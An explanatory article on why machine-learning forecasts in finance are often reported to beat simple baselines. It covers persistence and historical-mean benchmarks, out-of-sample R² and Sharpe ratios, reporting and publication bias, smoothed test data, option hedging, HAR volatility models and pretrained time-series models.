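# Why Machine Learning Is So Often Reported to Beat Simple Baselines in Finance

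## What it takes to beat a simple baseline in finance

Financial forecasting means predicting a market quantity, such as next month's return on a share, from information available today. Since the late 1980s researchers have used machine learning for this, having a computer search a flexible family of formulas for the one that best fits past data. The best-known family is the neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple nonlinear functions. Many papers report that such models forecast markets better than simple rules do. The advantage often shrinks or disappears when other researchers repeat the comparison with a stronger rule or cleaner data, or include trading costs.

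A simple baseline is a forecast or portfolio rule with few or no parameters estimated from data. One example is the persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's value of a share index will equal today's. If the index stands at 4,200 and moves by about 1% on a typical day, this forecast is typically off by only about 42 points, and on a chart the line of forecasts nearly covers the line of actual values. A neural network with the same typical error looks just as accurate, but it is no more useful than assuming the index won't change.

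### Targets and their baselines

The persistence forecast is the natural baseline for a price level, but most finance researchers forecast returns, the percentage gain or loss over a day, month or year. For the return on a whole market, the usual baseline is the historical mean, which forecasts that the next return will equal the average of past returns. The historical mean works badly for a single share because one company's average past return is mostly luck. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) compared thirteen models on US shares and used a forecast of zero excess return as the baseline. Excess return is the return above the risk-free rate that short-term government bills pay.

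Volatility, the size of the typical swing in returns, is much easier to forecast than the returns themselves. Turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks, so recent volatility is already a good forecast that a new model has to beat. *Financial Forecasting, Non-linear Time Series in*, an encyclopedia article by González-Rivera and Lee (2009), accordingly treats models of the average return separately from models of the variance. Interest-rate spreads, such as the gap between the yields on corporate and government bonds, also move slowly, so the persistence forecast, which assumes the spread will stay where it is, is also hard to beat.

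Default and fraud are rare yes-or-no outcomes. If 2% of borrowers default, a rule that labels every borrower safe is right 98% of the time but useless to a lender. A fair baseline is the past default rate, or a short formula that estimates a probability from a few facts such as income and payment history.

### Training, validation and test data

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its data as well as lasting ones, so researchers split the data into parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training data and use the validation data to choose its settings, such as how many layers a network has or how heavily to penalise complicated formulas. They then measure performance on the test data. A result is out-of-sample if the researchers did not use the data behind it to fit or choose the model. Validation results are not out-of-sample, because researchers use them to choose the settings.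 Test results also stop being out-of-sample once a researcher looks at them and changes the model in response.

In finance, the training, validation and test data must follow one another in time. Gu and colleagues split sixty years of monthly data into training (1957 to 1974), validation (1975 to 1986) and test (1987 to 2016) periods, and refitted each model once a year as new data came in. Companies publish their annual accounts months after the year ends, so a model that receives the figures too early uses information that was not yet available, an error called look-ahead bias. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues waited at least four months before using quarterly figures and at least six before using annual ones.

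Researchers find out whether a forecast would have made money by running a backtest, which simulates a trading rule on past data. The rule is often to build a long-short portfolio by buying the shares with the highest forecasts and selling short those with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

### Three measures

The root mean squared error, or RMSE, gives the typical size of a forecast error in the units of the target. For $T$ forecasts $\hat{y}_t$ of actual values $y_t$,

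$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}.$$

An RMSE has no meaning without a second RMSE to compare it with. The out-of-sample R² builds the comparison in. It is the share by which a model cuts squared forecast error relative to a stated baseline $b_t$:

$$R^2_{\text{oos}}=1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-b_t)^2}.$$

A value of 0.01 means the model's squared errors total 1% less than the baseline's, and a negative value means the baseline was better. The choice of $b_t$ can matter more than the choice of model. When Gu and colleagues measured a simple three-variable regression against a forecast of zero, its monthly R² was 0.16%. The same forecasts had an R² of 3.74% when measured against each share's historical mean. Replacing the regression with their best neural network added only 0.24 percentage points.

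For portfolios the standard measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate $r_f$ divided by the standard deviation of that excess return:

$$\text{SR}=\frac{\text{mean}(r_t-r_{f,t})}{\text{sd}(r_t-r_{f,t})}.$$

Authors usually annualize the Sharpe ratio, which means multiplying a monthly ratio by $\sqrt{12}$. The US market's annualized ratio over long periods is roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

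A more accurate forecast can be less profitable. Matuozzo, Yoo and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Equity Time Series Forecasting*, give the example of an index at 4,200 for which one model forecasts 4,210 and another 4,150. The index then falls to 4,190. The first forecast has half the error of the second, but a trader who followed it would have bought and lost money, while one who followed the second would have sold short and made a profit. A model that predicts the direction correctly more often can also earn less. In another of their examples, the returns on four days are +0.8%, +1%, +0.5% and −3%. A model that always forecasts a rise is right on three days and loses 0.7%, while one that forecasts a rise only on the third day is right on two and gains 1.7%.

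### Why returns are so hard to forecast

Gu and colleagues split the error of any return forecast into three parts. Approximation error arises when the chosen family of formulas cannot express the true relationship. Estimation error arises because the parameters must be estimated from limited data. Intrinsic error comes from news that nobody could have foreseen, and in share returns it is by far the largest of the three. A more flexible model reduces approximation error, but it has more parameters to estimate, and in such noisy data each extra parameter makes it easier to fit chance patterns.

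The simple baseline wins many comparisons because, though it may be crude, it has almost no estimation error. When Gu and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression with all 920 of their predictors (variables used to forecast returns), its out-of-sample R² was −3.46%, far worse than forecasting zero for every share in every month. Even one unnecessary parameter adds estimation error, so if returns were truly unpredictable, a fitted regression would on average do slightly worse than the historical mean. An out-of-sample R² of exactly zero relative to that mean is therefore weak evidence in the regression's favour.

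Competition keeps predictable patterns in prices small. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, traders who noticed would buy on Thursday, pushing up Thursday's price and shrinking the Friday gain until it was no longer worth pursuing. Under the efficient markets hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama developed, prices already reflect all that investors know, so changes in price are unpredictable. This cannot be exactly true, since nobody would then have a reason to pay for research. As Matuozzo and colleagues recount, Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the puzzle by arguing that prices leave out some information, and that skilled investors earn money for their work by exploiting this gap. A forecaster should therefore expect some predictability, but not much, and should expect a pattern to weaken after others discover it. Image classifiers don't face this problem, because learning to recognise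 an object doesn't change how it looks.

### What a small R² is worth

The best-known argument that tiny predictability matters comes from Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*. They were responding to Goyal and Welch, who showed in 2006 that the historical mean forecast the US stock market better than nearly all the regressions in the literature. Campbell and Thompson added two common-sense restrictions to the regressions. They set a fitted coefficient to zero if theory said it had the wrong sign, and they replaced any negative forecast of the market's excess return with zero. Many of the regressions then beat the historical mean by very small margins. One of the better predictors, the ratio of ten years' average company earnings to current share prices, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%.

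To put a value on such a number they wrote next month's excess return as

$$r_{t+1}=\mu+x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x_t$ is the part that a predictor reveals in advance, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is unforeseeable news. The R² is then the share of the variance of returns that comes from $x_t$. Consider an investor who weighs average return against variance, with $\gamma$ for the strength of the dislike of risk. An investor who knows only $\mu$ holds a constant share of wealth in stocks and earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the market's Sharpe ratio. An investor who also sees $x_t$ holds more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low, and earns

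$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

When $R^2$ and $S^2$ are both small, the proportional gain is close to $R^2/S^2$. An R² should therefore be judged against the squared Sharpe ratio, which is also small over a month. Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.108, which gives a square of about 1.2%. An R² of 0.43% thus raises the average excess return by 0.43/1.2, or 36%. For an investor with $\gamma=3$, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

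Some of this extra return compensates investors for extra risk. Campbell and Thompson therefore also calculated the fee an investor would pay for the forecasts, given realistic limits on borrowing and short selling. It was often about half a percentage point a year, before trading costs.

By the same formula, a monthly R² of 5%, which would be low in most sciences, would more than quintuple the investor's average excess return. Campbell and Thompson concluded that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe" and that investors should suspect them of being spurious. A report that a neural network explains 10% of the variance in next month's market return is probably mistaken.

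A forecast with an R² in the believable range is hard to distinguish from luck. A true R² of 0.43% means a correlation of about 0.066 with the next month's return. Over 30 years, or 360 months, the correlation between a worthless forecast and returns scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{360}$, or 0.053, so it will be at least 0.066 about one time in nine. It would take nearly 80 years of monthly data for the real forecast's expected correlation to be two standard deviations above zero. Conversely, Campbell and Thompson showed in an earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that a variable that does predict returns is quite likely to perform badly out of sample for an extended period. Data on thousands of individual shares help, but less than their number suggests, because shares rise and fall together.

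### From one share to thirty thousand

In July 1988 the econometrician Halbert White presented *Economic prediction using neural networks* at a conference, describing an attempt to find nonlinear patterns in the daily returns of IBM shares. White was already cautious, arguing that economic data made statistical inference central and required changes to the standard ways of training a network. White later worked with Ryan Sullivan and Allan Timmermann on data-snooping, the discovery of patterns by trying many rules on the same data. They wrote that tests of trading rules generally face this problem but rarely address it. During the 1990s other researchers applied networks to exchange rates, share indices and bankruptcies. Some reported clear gains over older methods, while others could not beat a no-change forecast.

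The modern form of the claim rests above all on Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), which circulated from 2018 before the *Review of Financial Studies* published it. It covers nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. For each share and month, it uses 94 characteristics, such as the company's size, its recent returns and how easily its shares trade. It also uses each characteristic multiplied by each of eight economy-wide variables, plus 74 industry labels, for a total of 920 predictors.

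Their main baseline was a regression on just three characteristics: size, book-to-market (a company's accounting value relative to its market price) and momentum (its return over the past year). This was a demanding baseline because earlier researchers had picked these three for their strong record. The study compared it with several kinds of model. The elastic net is a regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero. Principal components regression first condenses the predictors into a few weighted averages. A regression tree sorts shares into groups by successive yes-or-no splits; a random forest averages many such trees, and boosting adds up many small ones. The neural networks had one to five hidden layers, which sit between the input and the output.

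| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio, long-short | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.16% | 0.61 | 58% |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.39 | 152% |
| Principal components regression | 0.26% | 0.88 | 126% |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 | 134% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.81 | 144% |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 1.20 | 124% |
| Neural network, four layers | 0.39% | 1.35 | 127% |

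The Sharpe ratios are annual and belong to portfolios that buy the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sell short the tenth with the lowest, weighting larger companies more heavily. Turnover measures how much of the portfolio changes hands each month. The four-layer network's Sharpe ratio is more than double the baseline's. When Gu and colleagues gave every share equal weight, the gap was wider, at 2.45 against 0.83. They also combined the forecasts for individual shares into a forecast for the S&P 500 index. An investor who used the three-layer network's forecasts to move in and out of the index would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, against 0.51 for simply holding it.

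Gu and colleagues traced the gain to interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. The generalised linear model, which allowed curved relationships but no interactions, had an R² of only 0.19%. Adding layers to the neural network helped little, and performance peaked at three. They attributed this to the small amount of data and the weak signal. The three-layer network also beat the regression among the 1,000 largest companies, with an R² of 0.70% against 0.31%.

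This is careful work with a proper test period, and later researchers set out to test its result. Even its own figures show some weaknesses. Gu and colleagues ran a standard test of whether the networks' forecasts were more accurate than those of the three-variable regression, and the highest statistic for any network was 2.36. That passes the usual threshold for a single comparison, but not the threshold of 2.64 that they calculated for twelve comparisons at once. The Sharpe ratio of 1.35 also comes from the network that turned out best, and nobody could have known in 1987 which one that would be. When they instead used validation data to choose the model each year, the Sharpe ratio was 1.23. The machine-learning portfolios also replaced their holdings about twice as fast as the baseline portfolio, and the calculation left out trading costs. Later tests of such portfolios have therefore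 concentrated on costs and on small, illiquid shares.

### Reporting bias and publication bias

Readers can make these deductions because Gu and colleagues printed the results for all thirteen models. If they had printed only the four-layer network, the paper would have looked stronger and readers would have learned less. This kind of selection is called reporting bias: authors choose which of a study's attempts, measures, samples or comparisons to show. It need not involve dishonesty. A researcher can do it by trying several networks, fixing what seems broken in the ones that fail and writing up only the one that works. Campbell and Thompson kept their methods simple so that nobody could accuse them of reporting bias.

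Publication bias acts on whole studies, since one in which the model beats the baseline is more likely to be written up, submitted and accepted than one in which it loses. The known predictors have very likely been selected in the same way. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 330 return predictors in published or circulated papers and say that a much larger set presumably failed and was never published.

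The two can produce identical papers. A worthless forecast looks as good as a real one over 30 years about one time in nine. If one team tries ten independent worthless forecasts, it has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that passes. If ten teams try one each, the chance that at least one team succeeds is the same. The single team could correct the problem by disclosing its nine other attempts, but the successful team among the ten ran one test, reported it honestly, and has no way of knowing about the other nine teams' unpublished studies.

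## Weak and missing baselines

Even without luck or unreported attempts, a model can also appear to beat simple forecasts if the paper compares it with a rule that is easy to beat or leaves out a rule that would have beaten it. Every number in the paper can be correct, so checking the calculations won't reveal the problem.

### How the baseline decides the result

Suppose a share index stands at about 5,000 and moves by about 1%, or 50 points, on a typical day, and that nobody can predict the moves. The persistence forecast then has an RMSE of about 50 points, or 1% of the index. Its correlation with the actual values is nearly perfect. If $\sigma_e$ is the typical daily move and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the index level over the test period, the correlation is roughly

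$$\rho=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_y^2}}.$$

An index that ranges between 4,000 and 6,000 over a few years might have a $\sigma_y$ of 700 points, which gives a correlation of 0.997. A longer test period would bring the correlation closer to 1, because the index would range more widely while its daily moves stayed the same size. A correlation above 0.99 on price levels is therefore not evidence of skill.

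Now suppose a neural network forecasts the same index with an RMSE of 55 points. On its own, an error of 1.1% looks excellent. Its authors might compare it with a moving average, which forecasts that tomorrow's close will equal the average of the last $n$ closes. Traders use moving averages all the time, so an author could choose one in good faith. But the average lags behind the index, and if daily moves are independent its RMSE is

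$$50\sqrt{1+\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}}.$$

| Baseline | RMSE of the baseline | Error of the network (55 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 closes | 134 points | 59% lower |
| Average of the last 5 closes | 74 points | 26% lower |
| Persistence forecast | 50 points | 10% higher |

The network's forecasts are the same in every row. An author who reports only the top row can truthfully write that deep learning cut the error by more than half.

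Another way to avoid a strong baseline is to rank complex models against each other, since one of them has to come first. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, ranked nine neural network designs on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. Saidd was otherwise careful, giving every design the same tuning budget, training each final model from three random starting points and keeping the data in time order across 918 runs. A convolutional network called ModernTCN came first, with an average rank of 1.33. The "classical baseline" was itself a neural network, and its errors were ten to a hundred times those of the newer designs, which made them all look good.

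The design included no persistence forecast, which assumes that the price won't change, so the ranking doesn't show whether even the top-ranked model improved on that assumption. Saidd also found that no network predicted the direction of the price better than a coin toss in any of 54 combinations of model, market and horizon.

### An audit of index forecasts

Sitaula and Opitz (2026) published an audit of this kind of forecast in November, titled *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, using daily data from January 2006 to July 2025. Their nine inputs were the current close, the VIX (a measure of the volatility that option prices imply), the value of the dollar, the US central bank's main interest rate, unemployment, consumer sentiment and three indicators that chart traders calculate from past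 prices. They took the economic variables from an influential 2022 study by Bhandari and colleagues, who had reported good results for the same index.

Sitaula and Opitz used the first 80% of the data, about 3,840 trading days up to September 2021, for training, and set aside the last tenth of those days for validation. They tested the models on the remaining 966 or so days, which included the fall in share prices in 2022 and the recovery that followed. They based the scaling of the inputs on training data alone, so that the models received no information about later price levels.

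Sitaula and Opitz compared five kinds of linear regression with two kinds of neural network. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one day at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier days. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with extra components that control what the summary keeps and discards. Each network received five days of inputs. The researchers tried 24 designs of different width and depth, used the validation data to choose training settings for each, and trained each design 30 times from different random starting weights, for a total of 720 networks.

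The table shows the best or most stable design of each type. The network figures are averages over the 30 runs, and the last column shows the out-of-sample R² relative to the persistence forecast, calculated from each RMSE.

| Model | RMSE (index points) | R² relative to persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence forecast | 53.16 | 0 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | −3.1% |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | −3.4% |
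| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | −4.8% |
| Best linear regression (lasso) | 54.63 | −5.6% |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | −12.0% |

No design had a lower average error than the persistence forecast. Without that forecast in the top row of the table, machine learning would seem to beat a simple baseline, because the best LSTM beat the best of five linear regressions. The regressions were a poor baseline because most of their inputs contained almost no information about the next day and mainly added estimation error. Correlation barely distinguished the models, since it was about 0.997 for all of them and highest for the persistence forecast.

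Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten networks, which cancels some of the randomness in training. This lowered the RMSE to 53.90 for the LSTM and 53.71 for the RNN. They then ran a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average gap between two forecasts' squared errors is larger than day-to-day variation would produce by chance. The p-values were 0.18 and 0.25, so neither average differed significantly from the persistence forecast. The 966 days of data are too few to tell whether the networks are slightly worse than persistence or equal to it.

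The audit covers one index, one forecast horizon and one split between training and test data. Its design also put the networks at a disadvantage, because they were trained to forecast the level of the index, which was never much above 4,500 in the training data but passed 6,000 in the test period, so they had to extrapolate. A network that forecast the change from today's close would not have had this problem, and Sitaula and Opitz recommend returns, volatility or direction as better targets. One passage of the paper gives the three-layer RNN an RMSE of 54.62 instead of 53.97, though both are above 53.16. The audit is good evidence against a common research design, but it doesn't rule out a better-designed network beating persistence.

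### Smoothing the test data

Some researchers clean the price series before using it. The usual method, wavelet denoising, splits a series into slow and fast movements, discards the small fast ones and puts the rest back together. Researchers can reasonably train a model on smoothed data if they test it on real prices. Sitaula and Opitz object when the test data is smoothed too, because the reported error is then the distance between the forecast and a smoothed curve, and nobody can trade at the prices on that curve.

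Suppose each close of the unpredictable index that moves by 50 points a day is replaced with the average of that close, the one before and the one after. The smoothed series moves by only $50/\sqrt{3}$, or about 29 points a day, so the persistence forecast now has an RMSE of 29. Successive changes in the smoothed series share two of their three daily moves, so a forecaster who expects two-thirds of the latest change to continue gets the RMSE down to about 22. The index itself is as unpredictable as before, but each smoothed value already contains the next day's close, which is a form of look-ahead bias.

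In this example, adding a persistence forecast would not expose the problem, because it would also be calculated on the smoothed series. The model would beat it by 22 to 29, and the paper would seem to contain a proper baseline. A reader has to check that both errors were measured against actual closing prices.

Sitaula and Opitz name three practices that make results look better: smoothing the test data, omitting the persistence forecast and reporting only the best of many training runs. They write that together these can lower the reported RMSE from about 55 points to about 34. This figure is an estimate; they report no run on a smoothed target and give no table to support the 34. They put the effect of smoothing at 10 to 20 points and the effect of reporting the best run at 1 to 3, so a drop of 21 is near the top of the combined range. Omitting the persistence forecast doesn't change any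 RMSE, but it deprives readers of the number they need to judge the others.

Their own runs do support the claim about the best run. The six one-layer RNN designs had average RMSEs between 56.16 and 58.79, but the luckiest of the 180 individual runs scored 52.99, just below the persistence forecast's RMSE.

### Options

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a given date. The standard way to value one is the Black–Scholes formula, whose inputs are the asset's price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the asset's volatility. A trader can look up all of these except the volatility, which has to be estimated. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the formula since the early 1990s.

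Ruf and Wang (2020), in *Neural networks for option pricing and hedging*, read about 150 papers on the subject and tabulated which methods other than neural networks each one used for comparison. Of the 139 entries in their table, some of which cover more than one paper, 45 list no such method. Ten of the 45 used only prices simulated from a known formula, so the researcher could measure the network against the true answer, but the other 35 used market data. Leaving out a benchmark did not become less common over time, with 31 of the 102 entries from before 2010 listing none, compared with 14 of the 37 from 2010 onwards. Only eight entries include a linear regression, and one of those is Ruf and Wang's own study. More than half of the abstracts emphasise how well the networks performed.

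Papers that made a comparison usually made it with the Black–Scholes formula, and the result could depend on which volatility they used. Most used historical volatility, calculated from the asset's past returns. Implied volatility, which traders work out backwards from current option prices, is usually the better input because it reflects the market's forecast. Ruf and Wang describe a 2006 study by Blynski and Faseruk in which a network beat the formula with historical volatility but lost to it with implied volatility. However, using the implied volatility of the same contract that is being priced makes the baseline impossible to beat, because the formula then reproduces the contract's price exactly, by definition.

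That version is a fair baseline for hedging, however. A dealer who has sold a call loses money if the share price rises, and can offset the risk by holding some shares. If the dealer holds $\delta$ shares while the share price goes from $S_0$ to $S_1$ and the option price from $C_0$ to $C_1$, the hedging error, leaving out a small amount of interest, is

$$\delta\,(S_1-S_0)-(C_1-C_0).$$

The dealer wants this error to be as close to zero as possible on average. The Black–Scholes formula gives a value for $\delta$, called the delta, which is the amount the option price should change when the share price rises by one unit.

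In a companion study, *Hedging with linear regressions and neural networks*, Ruf and Wang trained a network to output $\delta$ directly. They used daily prices of S&P 500 options from 2010 to 2019, fitting the network on 900 days, testing it on the next 180 and repeating this over 14 windows. They also used trade records for options on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies. The network had two hidden layers of 30 units, and its mean squared hedging error was well below that of the Black–Scholes delta, even though the formula used each contract's own implied volatility. Ruf and Wang write that this result satisfied them at first. They then tried to find out what the network had learned.

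The network's advantage came from the leverage effect, the tendency of volatility to fall when share prices rise. A higher share price makes a call more valuable, but the fall in volatility offsets some of that gain, so the call gains less than the Black–Scholes formula predicts and the dealer needs fewer shares to hedge it. For a put, the two effects work in the same direction, and the dealer needs a larger hedge. A linear regression that includes the leverage effect performed about as well as the network and sometimes better, with an error 15 to 20% below that of the Black–Scholes delta. Even multiplying the delta by 0.9 for calls and 1.1 for puts worked very well.

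The network's gain was therefore real and held up on new data. But it came from one correction that the baseline lacked and that two fixed numbers can supply, not from the network's ability to fit complicated functions. As far as Ruf and Wang knew, nobody had used these regressions as a benchmark for more complicated models before. Any earlier finding that a network hedged better than Black–Scholes could have come from the same correction.

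### Volatility

The usual simple baseline for volatility is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009. It is a linear regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month:

$$v_{t+1}=\beta_0+\beta_d\,v_t^{\text{day}}+\beta_w\,v_t^{\text{week}}+\beta_m\,v_t^{\text{month}}+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Volatility fades slowly after a shock, and the HAR model describes this well with only four coefficients, using averages of past volatility over three different periods. A researcher who compares a neural network only with a constant, or with yesterday's volatility alone, will find a large improvement that the HAR model would have matched.

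In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast the next day's volatility for the companies in the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2024, including companies that later dropped out of the index. They estimated each day's volatility from the share's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. They trained four kinds of network with three training algorithms each, tuned the twelve combinations separately and ran each one 13 times. The test data contained 564,795 observations.

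The measure was squared error as a fraction of the target's variance, so lower is better. The HAR model, in a version with weekly, monthly and quarterly averages, scored 0.5671. The twelve networks' average scores ranged from 0.5747 to 0.5905. An ordinary linear regression scored 0.5751, about level with the best network. An author who used only that regression as a baseline could have reported a tie or a tiny win for deep learning. Every network did worse than the HAR model, although the best network's error was only a little over 1% higher.

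This test covers one-day-ahead forecasts made from a share's own past volatility. Networks may do better with other information, such as news or option prices, or with volatility measured from prices throughout the day. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Koa and colleagues, 2026) examined when flexibility helps by comparing 15 models, including HAR, in 30 artificial markets where the true process behind every series was known. Linear and autoregressive models often beat Transformers (the type of network behind large language models) in markets with changing volatility, extreme returns or sudden jumps. Neural models often needed more data just to match the simple baselines. Their larger gains came mainly when the market switched between hidden states or when returns followed a complicated distribution.

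### The historical mean and market returns

The historical mean is known as a strong baseline for market returns largely because of Welch and Goyal (2008), *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, the published version of the study to which Campbell and Thompson were responding. The paper tested variables that earlier researchers had proposed as predictors of the equity premium (the market's excess return), such as dividends relative to prices, interest rates and inflation. For each variable, Welch and Goyal repeatedly fitted a regression using only the data available when each forecast was made, forecast the next premium, and compared the forecast with the average of past premiums.

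Welch and Goyal also plotted the running total of the difference in squared errors, which rises when the predictor forecasts better than the mean and falls when it forecasts worse. The plot shows when a good result over a long test period comes from only a few years. For many predictors, much of the apparent success came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. They concluded that, in general, the regressions had forecast poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor time the market.

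Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, using data through 2021 and adding 29 variables from papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant even in the data used to fit them. Half of the remainder did badly out of sample. A few still performed reasonably well both in and out of sample, so some variables can beat the historical mean, but far fewer than the original papers suggest.

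These results matter for machine learning because many papers compare a network with a linear regression on the same predictors. If the regression is worse than the historical mean, the network can beat it just by keeping its forecasts closer to the average, and still be useless. The regression that Gu and colleagues fitted with all 920 predictors is an extreme example for individual shares. A network could have cut that regression's squared error by 3% and still done worse than a forecast of zero.

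Qi (1999), in *Nonlinear Predictability of Stock Returns Using Financial and Economic Variables*, reported that a neural network forecast US market returns more accurately than a linear regression on the same variables. Qi also reported that an investor who used the network to move in and out of shares would have made more money, with less risk, than one who used the regression. Racine (2001) could not reproduce the network's advantage.

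A linear regression gives every researcher the same coefficients from the same data, but a network's forecasts depend on its random starting weights and on when training stops. In Sitaula and Opitz's audit, the RMSE of one RNN design had a standard deviation of 7 points across runs with identical data and settings. This variation makes a network's result hard to replicate from a published description, and is another reason to compare it with a fixed rule.

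### One benchmark across many markets

Most of the comparisons so far cover one market at a time, and each team prepared its data differently. In *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, Bejarano, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran about a dozen forecasting methods on the same data. The data cover shares, corporate bonds, US government bonds, currencies, commodities, options, credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default), funding spreads and indicators of banks' financial health. They cleaned each dataset by the method of a leading academic paper on that market.

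*Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) reports the results by type of method. It comes from the Office of Financial Research, a part of the US Treasury that studies financial stability, where Bejarano works. The table gives the median out-of-sample R² relative to the historical mean. The hybrid methods are a separate family of two newer models.

| Target | Classical statistics | Hybrid | Deep learning |
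|---|---|---|---|
| Asset returns (12 datasets) | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.029 |
| Funding spreads (5 datasets) | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| Other, including bank indicators (8 datasets) | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.044 |

On asset returns, every family of methods did worse than the historical mean. The average R² was −0.26 for deep learning and −0.08 for the classical methods. These averages were lower than the medians, which means that the networks failed much more badly on some datasets. All these methods forecast each series from its own past alone, so the result doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues, whose networks used hundreds of predictors and learned from thousands of shares at once. It does count against the many studies that feed a network the past prices of one asset.

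Funding spreads provide the strongest evidence for deep learning in this benchmark. A funding spread, or basis, is the gap between two prices that would be equal if everyone could borrow freely, such as a government bond's price and the price implied by a futures contract on it. The gap widens when cash is scarce, as it predictably is around the end of each quarter. Flexible models can learn such repeating patterns, and the Office of Financial Research calls the gains large and genuine.

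The size of the gain again depends on the baseline. The historical mean is a weak baseline for a spread that moves slowly. Classical methods already reached a median R² of 0.569, so older statistics can deliver most of deep learning's 0.624. Moving from the classical methods to deep learning reduces the remaining squared error by about 13%. Scaled absolute error falls by more, from 0.69 to 0.49, or 29%. Both gains are worthwhile, but neither matches the Office's description of newer methods as doubling predictive accuracy.

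Pooling all 25 datasets can support opposite conclusions, depending on the summary statistic. Deep learning has a higher median R² than the classical methods (0.025 against −0.015), but a lower average R² (0.024 against 0.132). An author could report whichever favoured their preferred method, and readers could not tell from either pooled figure that the answer differs for returns and spreads.

### Pretrained time-series models

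The newest alternatives to simple baselines are pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Developers train one large network on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users apply it to a new series without further training. The hope for finance is that such a model would have less estimation error because it has already learned general patterns elsewhere.

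Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, tested six pretrained models against five networks that they trained from scratch on each share. The models forecast daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 trading days ahead, in ten windows between August 2024 and February 2026. The five shares and two ways of calculating returns made ten tasks. Counting only these two groups of models, the pretrained ones won eight tasks.

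Noguer i Alonso and Franklin also compared the models with a forecast of zero return. On Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, even the winning model had a larger error than this forecast. They ran ten significance tests against it, and only two showed a significant improvement: Chronos on Amazon shares and Moirai on Google shares, both with a p-value of 0.042. If none of the models had any skill and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten would pass the 5% threshold about 40% of the time. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin did not correct for running multiple tests, and describe the two results as exploratory.

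The Google result is also implausibly good. Moirai's average absolute error was 23% below that of the zero forecast. If errors followed a normal distribution, this would mean an R² of about 40% for the daily returns of one of the most heavily traded shares in the world. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin note that values in the research literature are typically below 1%. With only about 200 test days for each share, chance or a flaw in the data is a more likely explanation than skill.

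Their paper also compares TimesFM with a baseline that is clearly too easy to beat, a rule that forecasts each day's return to equal the return five trading days earlier. On Apple shares, TimesFM's error was 37% lower than this rule's but about 3% higher than the zero forecast's. The rule does badly because its error includes the random movement from five days earlier as well as that of the day being forecast. If returns are independent and normally distributed, its error is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the zero forecast, so predicting zero every day would also give an error 29% lower than the rule's.

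A much larger study, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025; results updated November 2026), reached a similar conclusion about models used as downloaded. It used daily excess returns covering 34 years and 94 countries and regions. The strongest conventional competitor was CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, which is a demanding benchmark but not a simple baseline. On US shares, CatBoost's out-of-sample R² was between −0.25% and −0.03%, depending on how many past days it received. The downloaded version of Chronos scored −46.9% with five days of past returns and −1.4% with 512.

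The long-short portfolios built from these forecasts were equally weighted and rebalanced daily. With 512 days of past returns, CatBoost had an annual Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before trading costs, and the downloaded Chronos had 2.92. A model can have both a negative R² and a high Sharpe ratio because the portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts. A model that exaggerates the size of every return has large squared errors, but it can still select the right shares if it ranks them correctly.

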